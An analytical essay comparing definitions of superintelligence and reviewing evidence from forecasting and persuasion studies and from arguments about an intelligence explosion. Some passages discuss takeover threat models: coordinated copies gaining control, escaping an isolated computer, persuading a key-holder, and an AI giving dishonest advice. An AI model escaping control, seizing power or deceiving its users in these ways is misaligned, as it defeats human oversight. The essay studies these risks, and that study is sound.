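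Ngo extended the idea to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together for a year. The notation helps show how widely other definitions differ. Bostrom's 1998 definition compares a machine with the best individual minds, so *n* is 1. *From AGI to ASI* uses the illustration of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years.

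Comparisons that specify both the number of people and how long they work don't form a single scale. A thousand people working for an hour and six people working for a month both put in about a thousand hours. Either group could search a large archive for a name, but the thousand could hardly design a bridge in an hour. A system might outperform the thousand at everything they can do in an hour and still do worse than the six at designing a bridge.

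Another reader pointed out that 8 billion people can't collaborate on a task for a year, so nobody could hold the contest. An examiner could instead give the machine problems that the whole world has tried and failed to solve. Solving one would be impressive, but it would not show that the machine could beat humanity at most tasks, including those people already do well.

### Two standard errors above the experts

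A definition can also specify how convincingly a machine must outperform people. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines superintelligence as the top level of a scale loosely modelled on one that ranks civilisations by the energy they use. An examiner collects a large set of tasks, sorts them into families, and gives them to the AI agent and to groups of human experts under the same conditions. Each result gets a quality score between 0 and 1.

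For each family *F*, Chojecki divides the agent's average lead by the standard error of that lead, which measures how much the average could vary by chance:

m(F) = (agent's average quality − experts' average quality) ÷ σ(F)

σ(F) = standard deviation of the task-by-task differences ÷ √(number of tasks in F)

The agent passes the family if m(F) is at least ζ. Coverage, written Γ, is the share of families it passes:

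Γ = number of families with m(F) ≥ ζ ÷ number of families

Chojecki set the cut-offs himself. He suggests a ζ of 2, which corresponds to the usual 95% standard of statistical significance, and requires examiners to publish the value they choose in advance. He requires a Γ of at least 0.95, but also requires the agent to pass every family, which would make Γ equal to 1. He says he keeps the 0.95 "as a reminder".

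The choice substantially affects the agent's chance of passing. Suppose there are twenty families, and the agent's true lead in each is three standard errors. Because its measured lead varies by chance, it has about an 84% chance of passing any one family. If the results are independent, it has a 3% chance of passing all twenty and a 15% chance of passing at least nineteen.

A greater problem is that the margin measures how sure we can be that the agent is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the differences between the agent and the experts have a standard deviation of 0.10:

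| Tasks in the family | Standard error | Lead needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With 10,000 tasks, an agent passes if it scores 0.702 and the experts score 0.700. Few people would say this agent "greatly exceeds" the experts, which Bostrom's definition requires. An examiner could fix this by choosing a minimum lead and requiring strong evidence that the true lead exceeds it, but would then have to justify the minimum.

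Chojecki also allows the examiner to use the best automated systems in place of the human experts. The standard for superintelligence would then rise as those systems improved. If two equally good systems were far better than any person or other system, neither could pass, because each would have to beat the other.

To qualify as a superintelligence on this scale, an agent must outperform the experts, coordinate well, work cheaply, keep finding new tools and revising itself, and show that its self-improvement is not slowing down much. The definition therefore already includes part of the intelligence explosion, and a machine that outperformed every expert at everything but never improved itself would not qualify.

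Chojecki then proves that an agent at Level 3, which he calls "Baby AGI", will reach superintelligence with a finite amount of resources. The proof assumes that each margin below ζ grows by at least a fixed amount for every unit of resources the agent uses. If a margin starts at −10 and rises by at least 0.1 per unit, it will reach 2 within 120 units. People disagree about whether real systems improve this steadily, and the theorem does not help answer that question.

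### Overwhelming superintelligence

In early 2026, contributors to LessWrong argued about whether the word "superintelligence" was worth defending. Some people had started using it for systems that are very good at certain programming tasks but lose focus on others. One writer suggested accepting this usage and reserving "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is vastly smarter than humanity as a whole.

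The writer argued for the new term on practical grounds. People talk about many kinds of AI, and they will use the short, catchy word for whichever kind they are dealing with. A clumsy phrase that nobody wants to use in casual conversation is more likely to keep its meaning. Even researchers who worry about AI may soon spend most of their time studying moderately superhuman systems, and they would keep misunderstanding one another if the short word were reserved for the extreme case.

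Other contributors thought this gave up the word too easily. One argued that people should not abandon a word as soon as someone misuses it for publicity. Bostrom's definition already excludes a system that is good at only a few tasks, and nobody used to call Deep Blue or a pocket calculator a superintelligence. One supporter of a separate term accepted this historical point. He noted that the word brings to mind Superman, who is much stronger than the strongest man, but he thought that marketing was steadily taking it over. "Super" can mean just "above", and a group of specialists can do little to stop a company from using the word that way.

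Part of the disagreement was about which systems are dangerous. The proposer thought people might be able to build a machine smarter than any individual without everyone dying. A machine far smarter than humanity would probably kill everyone unless its goals matched a very narrow target. But a weaker system might also take people by surprise and make itself overwhelmingly powerful, and many moderately superhuman systems might gradually gain control even if no single one was a threat.

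In these cases, whether an AI is superintelligent depends heavily on what counts as one system. If a company runs a million copies of an AI that is slightly better than the best expert, the copies might be overwhelming together if they coordinate well, even though no single copy is. One contributor therefore recommended comparing all machine intelligence with as much human intelligence as people can coordinate. This makes sense for judging danger, but the result then depends partly on how well people cooperate, since a less intelligent machine could win if governments are quarrelling.

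A rival proposal, "takeover-capable AI", does not refer to intelligence. Its supporter argued that people are worried about the ability to take over, and that a system could have this ability without being in a different class of intelligence. Individual people have conquered much of the known world while being cleverer than those around them in only a few ways.

Whether a system can take over also depends on the world's defences. A program might be takeover-capable only until engineers fix the security flaws it would have used. It might need great ability to escape from an isolated computer, but much less if its owner had already put it in charge of a factory. One critic of the term "overwhelming superintelligence" objected that it also depends on the world but appears to describe only the machine's intelligence. The term's proposer thought this dependence was useful because it shows that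 people can avoid disaster either by not building such a machine or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm.

The critic also wanted to distinguish AI that nobody could control from AI that could build an uncontrollable successor. People might still prevent disaster from the second kind by keeping it away from the computing power it would need. "Takeover-capable" covers both kinds, so it is a good name for what people want to prevent, but they can't use it to work out which precautions would be effective.

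### The word in public documents

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the work has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the political commentator Steve Bannon, according to *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

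The call does not define superintelligence. A paragraph of context above it comes closest, describing the companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately (an *n* of 1 in Ngo's notation) or everyone together (an *n* of 8 billion).

News reports used looser descriptions. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) as AI "capable of outsmarting humans". Taken literally, a ban based on AFP's description would include chess programs, since they can outsmart humans at chess.

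In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), one signatory explained that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying or losing control of the future is very low, though it need not be zero. People can agree with that without agreeing on an exact threshold. A law needs more precision, because a company has to know whether a planned system would be illegal.

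*Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "full AGI" for a system that can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. This is close to what the Statement's signatories want to ban as superintelligence. But a system that only matched the best experts would be a full AGI without significantly outperforming them, so the ban might not cover it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, rejects the term AGI as too vague because AI systems are good at some tasks and bad at others, so there is no clear point at which AGI has been reached. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems that are "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". This definition is still somewhat vague, because "virtually" is as open to interpretation here as in Bostrom's definition. The paper's policy recommendations avoid the problem by concentrating on three dangerous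 abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research.

According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, leaked documents showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. Accountants can check revenue, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A collection of narrow products could meet this definition, and a highly capable system that OpenAI never released would not. Morris and colleagues similarly reject definitions that depend on deployment, because legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use.

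Legislators have also classified models by the amount of calculation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This presumption triggers extra duties for the developer, but it does not define superintelligence. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, whereas nobody can compare a machine with people until the machine exists. But if a better algorithm produces an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculation, that model can fall below the threshold.

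### One system, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how differently such definitions can classify the same systems. It takes the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks and tests it against five kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition measures | Were the systems AGI? |
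|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Ability to do economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Place in Morris and colleagues' levels | Only "Emerging AGI" |
| Range of human mental abilities | No, because of weaknesses such as poor long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No, because the best competition entry scored 24% on puzzles that people find easy |

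The first and fourth definitions can give opposite answers about the same system, even when both use a well-educated adult as the standard. Under the first, the system has to beat that adult on a chosen set of tasks. Under the fourth, it has to match the adult in each of ten areas of mental ability, so great knowledge can't make up for a poor memory. A person can overstate a result by testing a system against the first definition and describing it in words that suggest the fourth.

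The author chose and scored the definitions alone, and says that others still need to repeat the exercise. The 24% came from a 2025 competition on the second version of Chollet's benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the third version, depending on the harness. The versions are too different to compare the scores directly, but the 24% is no longer a good reason to say that AI systems learn poorly. New results may change the answer in a row of the table, but the rows would still measure different things.

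Whether Astra's 99.9% counts as superhuman can depend on the definition. People can solve every environment in the benchmark, but this does not mean that each person can solve them all. Suppose every expert solves 95% of the environments in the time allowed, but they miss different ones, so a group pooling its answers gets 100%. Astra would then outperform each expert but not the group.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra at this kind of task |
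|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, because it beats each person |
| *t*-AGI | Passes for the time the experts had, but might fail if they had longer |
| Expert-group margin | Fails, because the group scores higher |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Could pass if "all humans" means each person and a five-point lead is significant, but fails if it means everyone together |

Astra can't qualify as a superintelligence through its results on one kind of task, because all these definitions cover at least most cognitive tasks. But a single kind of task can prevent a system from qualifying. If a group of experts gets full marks on some tasks, no machine can do better, so under Chojecki's stricter rule no machine can qualify on a test that includes them. An examiner could reasonably leave those tasks out, but that choice would affect whether any machine could qualify, however capable it was.

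## Capability and power in place of intelligence

The result of comparing a machine with people depends on which tools the people may use. Testing an accountant without a spreadsheet doesn't measure what she can do in practice. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" have made it harder to reason about advanced AI, and they replace them with "capability" and "power".

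### Why they drop the word

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the familiar chart that ranks species by intelligence and extends the line far beyond humans. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they doubt that intelligence has a one-dimensional scale, but their main objection is that the chart measures intelligence when what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from people before technology, but their knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. In a sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

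Comparing modern people with ancient ones shows how much power people can gain from tools without any change in their brains. But because the comparison holds biology constant, it can't show how much biology matters. Chimpanzees never built up a comparable stock of tools, presumably because of something about their brains. A machine might have the kind of advantage modern people have over ancient ones, the kind people have over chimpanzees, or both.

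Narayanan and Kapoor restate the worry about superintelligence in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads people to lose control of them. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing, but they want to prevent it from giving AI systems more power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend methods that engineers already use, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

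Replacing "intelligence" with "capability" and "power" makes some questions much easier to answer. A bank can find out which accounts an AI system can move money from without deciding how intelligent the system is. But capability can lead to power. A program that is very good at finding security flaws may gain access that nobody gave it, and a very persuasive one may talk an employee into granting it access. The new terms make it easier to state the question of how far capability turns into power, but answering it requires evidence.

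Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. They argue that people are special because we use tools and can make other intelligences part of our own. The claim is hard to refute because a person with an AI adviser can always take its advice, so the pair need never do worse than the AI alone. But this would remain true however good the AI became, even if the person added nothing. For example, someone who plays every move that Stockfish suggests will beat the world champion without contributing anything. The claim also assumes that the AI gives its honest best advice, and people worry that it might not.

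In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that two worldviews can contradict each other and yet each seem tautological to the people who hold it. The original essay, however, makes two predictions that could turn out to be false.

### What they predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines far outperform people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation. They say few real tasks are like this, and for those that are, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the overall system. In many other areas, chance limits how well anyone can do. Nobody can remove what they call the "irreducible error" in predicting an election, just as nobody can average better than −1 bit when predicting tosses of a fair coin. They think trained people are already close to that limit in forecasting and persuasion.

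They therefore predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They say this holds particularly for teams, and especially for people with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

They don't say how large a lead would be meaningful. They also say it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as giving poorly calibrated probabilities or losing patience in an argument. They argue that a ceiling exists and that trained people are near it. The first claim is hard to deny, so the evidence matters mainly for the second.

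### Forecasting against trained people

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares them with AI systems on two kinds of question: dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions, which come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

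In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI led the main leaderboard. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The gap is therefore not evidence that they differ in accuracy, but it doesn't show that they are equal either. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI system from a publicly named developer to do so. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming superforecasters.

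Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The institute extrapolates from those forecasts and admits that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments have shown that teams do better than individuals. This objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since they specified teams. Good Judgment also points out that few of the questions resemble the problems that governments bring to forecasters. For example, one market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

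Another complaint is that the models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any forecaster had beaten those prices. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly done better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Perhaps the price is already about as accurate as any forecast could be, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or perhaps the models and the human forecasters both rely on it too heavily to show how well they could predict without it.

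The forecasting site Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in four quarterly contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of its analyses, gives the bots' scores as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where zero would be a tie. Only the second result could plausibly be due to chance. These contests match the wording of the prediction better than ForecastBench does, but the last was in the second quarter of 2025, and AI systems have improved greatly since then.

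More recent evidence comes from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions on subjects such as the Nepali elections and whether the United States would attack Iran. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. An AI won the cup for the first time on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

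Luck has a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions. Partway through the summer, Preseen's AI had fallen to fortieth, and only two of the ten best humans from the spring were still in the top ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The tournaments also compare AIs with individuals rather than teams.

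The prediction still holds as worded, though it looks less safe than it did in 2025. AI has caught up with the best individual forecasters, but nobody has shown that it meaningfully outperforms a current team. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls forecasting a great test case. He argues that if AI stops at the level of the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, but if it goes far beyond that level, they are probably wrong. He expects the answer to be clear within two years. A halt would support their view about forecasting, but it would be weaker evidence about skills in which chance plays a smaller part.

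The prediction also leaves out speed and cost. The company FutureSearch sold Alexander a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters may take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months by betting on Kalshi, a prediction market. He told Alexander that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money. These cases count against the view that speed seldom matters, because they suggest that a system no more accurate than the best humans could still gain power by making many more forecasts, until it ran out of badly priced bets.

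Someone who wants to steer events needs a harder kind of forecast, about what would happen if they acted in a certain way. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind about a year earlier, and that the experts he consulted thought the systems were still behind the best humans. A high rank in the Metaculus Cup doesn't measure this skill.

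### Persuasion against trained people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a human or an AI, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

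| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

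The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It replied with 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

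In the fourth experiment, the persuaders tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers in text, so a trusted friend or an experienced negotiator might do better against an AI.

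None of this plainly contradicts the prediction about self-interest. The first three experiments measured opinions rather than actions. The fourth measured an action that cost money, but a donor may well want to help children. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this problem in advance. Discussing an earlier test in which AI models tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, they noted that people often donate voluntarily. The fourth experiment would refute their prediction if self-interest meant only money, but they clearly didn't mean that.

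The experiments weaken the reason behind the prediction much more than the prediction itself. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion, an AI could not have beaten world-class debaters by more than four points, or raised over three times as much as professional fundraisers. People may resist harder when their own interests are at stake, which would lower the limit in those cases, but this is a new argument and needs its own evidence. A researcher could test it by offering people a choice between two payments and having humans and AIs argue for the smaller one.

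Another possible reply is to treat slow typing as a minor human failing, like impatience, and correct for it. The prediction would then hold, since the slowed AI only tied with the debaters. But people who use an AI to persuade others have no reason to slow it down.

### Better equipment or a better mind

The tie between the debaters and the slowed AI is also good evidence for another way of avoiding the word "intelligence". Some people argue that what others call superintelligence is an ordinary mind that thinks faster, remembers more, never gets tired, and can run as many copies that share what they learn. They see it as different from a human mind only in the way that a crane is different from a person lifting by hand. On this view, a machine's mistakes will be familiar ones, made faster and on a larger scale, so people can study them in advance. People would have little to study if they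 could never follow the machine's thoughts.

The argument correctly distinguishes two claims that writers often conflate: that computers are much faster than neurons, and that a machine will have a kind of thought that humans can't have. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. But Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence don't require a better mind. Only his quality form does, and the argument needs to show that this form is impossible.

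One attempt to show this is to list the basic ways of solving a problem and claim that no others exist, but listing them doesn't prove that the list is complete. Another is to count a result as intelligent only if somebody could explain it to a person who had enough time. This condition is very weak, because a person with enough time, a pencil and unlimited paper could follow any computer program one step at a time. If a computer runs a million billion steps a second, a person following one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its work. The person could in principle follow every step, but would lose any contest with the machine long before finishing.

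The line between equipment and mind is also unclear. A human brain is made of the same sorts of cells as a chimpanzee's and is about three times as large. Someone could call that better equipment, but the chimpanzee would still be at a disadvantage. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's better equipment was enough to beat the champions.

### Is power part of the definition?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of combining the two. It argues that defining intelligence as predicting and steering merges understanding with acting. If intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, so the book's conclusion follows from its choice of words. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, made a related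 complaint earlier about Bostrom's step from intelligence to power.

The review points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. Steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and some means of acting. According to Reason, language models only predict, and the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are traditional software that engineers write and can understand. The last claim was already doubtful when the review appeared, because developers were training models by trial and error on tasks with many steps, so the models learned much of the planning themselves.

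The charge is fair when someone calls a machine intelligent because it predicts well, then concludes that it can steer because intelligence includes steering. The meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through that argument. But people can use the definition without arguing this way. They can test prediction and steering separately, and say that Google Maps predicts well but hardly steers at all.

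A defender can also reply that power is the subject. People fear a machine that can get its way even when they resist, and they are entitled to a word for whatever gives it that ability. Some power comes from bodily strength or a lucky position. A bear can overpower a hiker because it is strong, and a king may rule because his father did. But people came to dominate bears without either advantage. The power that remains after we set those sources aside is the property they mean, and "intelligence" is a reasonable name for it.

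*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay by another writer who expects disaster, takes a similar view. It defines intelligence as whatever allows someone to choose what happens, even against active opposition. Building a machine with more intelligence than all of humanity then means giving up control, by definition. This is the review's objection, and the essay openly accepts it. Making the conclusion true by definition does no harm as long as everyone sees that the open question is now whether anyone will build such a machine, which the definition doesn't settle. The essay says that language models are not intelligent in this sense.

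The essay also argues that a machine would need only a small, consistent advantage. This is right in many contests. A player who wins 55% of single games has about a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of 1,001 independent games. But the calculation assumes that every game counts equally and that the weaker side can't end the match. If the first game decides whether people switch the machine off, its chance of staying on is only 55%.

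The reply therefore answers the charge that the definition is circular. The definition describes a coherent property that a system could have or lack, and an examiner could test for it by giving several systems the same resources and seeing which achieves more. The reply doesn't show that a machine acquires this property as its test scores rise. It also sets aside the advantages of a lucky starting position, which matter for safety. An AI that starts with a company's servers, money and millions of customers might do great harm with only moderate intelligence, and anyone trying to prevent that has to count all its power, wherever it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor's vocabulary is better for this purpose.

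### Problems that are hard for any mind

The review in Reason adds that markets and societies may be too complex for anyone to predict. There is no shortcut to predicting what some systems will do, so a greater mind would face the same uncertainty as we do. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the venture capital firm Pebblebed, makes a similar argument from computer science. Its author, who helped to start Facebook's AI laboratory, says that no solid concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence, so nobody can prove theorems about it. That goes too far, since Leike and Hutter proved several theorems about universal intelligence. But he is right that computer scientists understand the difficulty of problems much better than they understand intelligence.

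His main examples are problems called NP-complete. One is deciding whether a map has a round trip through every city that is shorter than a stated length. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds such a route when there is one. With 20 cities there are about 61 quadrillion round trips, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. Most experts believe that no efficient method exists, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no computer program, however intelligent, can solve every case efficiently.

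Pebblebed's essay suggests that people could use such problems to confine an AI, as cryptographers use hard problems to protect messages. It also predicts that an AI would run into many of them without our help. The argument refutes the idea that a superintelligence could work out anything it liked. A plan that depended on finding the best of an astronomical number of options might be impossible for any machine.

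But these results apply to methods that must work in every case. Particular cases can be much easier. In 2006, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter. A delivery company only needs a shorter route than its competitors use. Similarly, nobody knows whether perfect play in chess would lead to a win or a draw, but Stockfish still beats every human. These results limit all minds, but they don't establish how far below the limit people are.

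A hard problem also blocks only the methods that require solving it. A good cipher may stop any machine from reading a message without the key, but a person usually holds the key, and a machine that can't break the cipher might persuade that person to reveal the key.

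## The intelligence explosion argued without the word intelligence

Hard problems limit every mind, but we can't infer from them how quickly a machine could get from our level to the limit. Bostrom's equation for that speed is dI/dt = E/R, where E is the effort that goes into improving a system and R is its recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. The equation assumes that intelligence, I, is a number. Several writers have tried to argue for or against an explosion without that assumption.

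### What Bostrom's equation was for

To get growth faster than exponential, Bostrom supposed that a constant amount of human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. The same effort then produces larger and larger gains, so recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/I. At a point he calls the crossover, the system contributes as much to its own improvement as its developers do. If we set both the developers' effort and the system's intelligence to 1 at the crossover, the total effort afterwards is 1 + I, and the equation becomes:

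dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

Here k is about 0.039 per month, the value that gives an 18-month doubling when the system doesn't help. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that, with this value, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the end of the eighteenth month, and then becomes infinite. Without the system's help, the thousandfold gain would take 15 years.

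Bostrom did not believe that a real system would reach the infinity in his equations. He wrote that the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner, and that the equations were "intended for illustration only". He also wrote that using a single dimension was not essential, because one could instead represent a system's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space.

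However, the equation itself needs a single number, so anyone who gives up that number has to name the abilities that will grow and explain what will make them grow.

### Chalmers's two abilities

Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion without the word "intelligence" in 2010. The usual form of his argument, which does use the word, goes from human-level AI to AI that is more intelligent than any human, and from there to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

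He then replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is an ability that helps to produce more of itself, and his example is programming. H is an ability we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. The argument has three premises, although Chalmers combines the first two:

1. People can create a system with more G than they have.
2. Among the systems that follow, an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
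3. For any level of H, there is some level of G high enough to guarantee it.

G and H will therefore both rise far above human levels, unless something stops these systems from using their abilities. Suppose people have a programming ability of 100 and can build a system with 110. By the second premise, that system can build one with at least 121, which can build one with at least 133. After 49 generations, programming ability is more than a hundred times the human level.

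The mathematics is sound, and the premises only need to hold for one type of system, and only for enough generations to get far beyond us. H also doesn't have to rise in the programmers themselves. For example, we have little reason to expect a better programmer to be happier, but it may be better at creating happy systems, if it chooses to.

Leaving out the word "intelligence" makes it easier to see which premises the argument depends on. The first premise assumes little, and it is easier to accept now than it was in 2010. The second premise produces the explosion. If a 10% increase in G led to an increase of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, G would level off about 21% above the human level. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none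 of the commentators had focused on it.

A teacher in one of his audiences applied Good's argument to teaching. A superteacher could train people to be even better teachers, who would train better ones still, so there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Hardly anyone expects this. A teacher who is 10% better than another probably can't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching than the other's pupils, and there is a limit to how much a human brain can learn. Programming may be different, but showing that requires evidence about programming.

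The third premise, that H rises with G, determines whether the explosion matters to anyone else. When "intelligence" stood for both G and H, this premise was easy to miss because it amounted to saying that intelligence rises when intelligence rises. Using two names makes it an empirical claim, since a machine could become a superb programmer without getting much better at making peace or treating cancer. Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations an open question, though he suspects there will be enough of them to make an explosion interesting. H also needs room to rise, so it can't be a measure with a fixed ceiling, such as the average log score.

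The argument still needs a scale when it is made without the word "intelligence". Chalmers notes that if the original argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. The same is true of programming ability. Suppose each generation of machines can manage programs ten times as long as the last. Measured by program length, ability rises tenfold each time. If we instead count the digits in that length, ability goes from 4 to 5 to 6, and the proportional gains shrink. The second premise therefore holds on the first scale and fails on the second, although the machines are the same. Anyone defending the premise has to choose a scale on which "10% better" means something, such as how long a system takes to finish a given piece of work.

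The premises also don't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year at one a week, and about a century at one every two years. Chalmers expected superintelligence within decades of the first AI that outperforms every human, partly because such systems would run on much faster hardware than brains. Hanson objected that a conclusion on this timescale was too weak to be interesting, since average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and human culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person. His reply is convincing, but he is defending an explosion over decades or centuries, while people who fear a fast take-off have days or months in mind.

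### Davis's objection and five questions

In his review of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis accused it of treating intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value" and objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*.

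According to the reply, Bostrom had made weaker claims than these, and Chalmers's version, which does without a single quantity, is if anything more plausible than Bostrom's. It then divides the case for an explosion into five questions:

1. Will the first superintelligence come from AI systems that improve themselves?
2. If so, how much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that makes it easier to improve that same ability?
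3. Will this ability improve faster and faster, or will it keep stalling?
4. If it speeds up, will the other abilities we care about improve with it or lag far behind?
5. How long will the process take: decades, months or hours?

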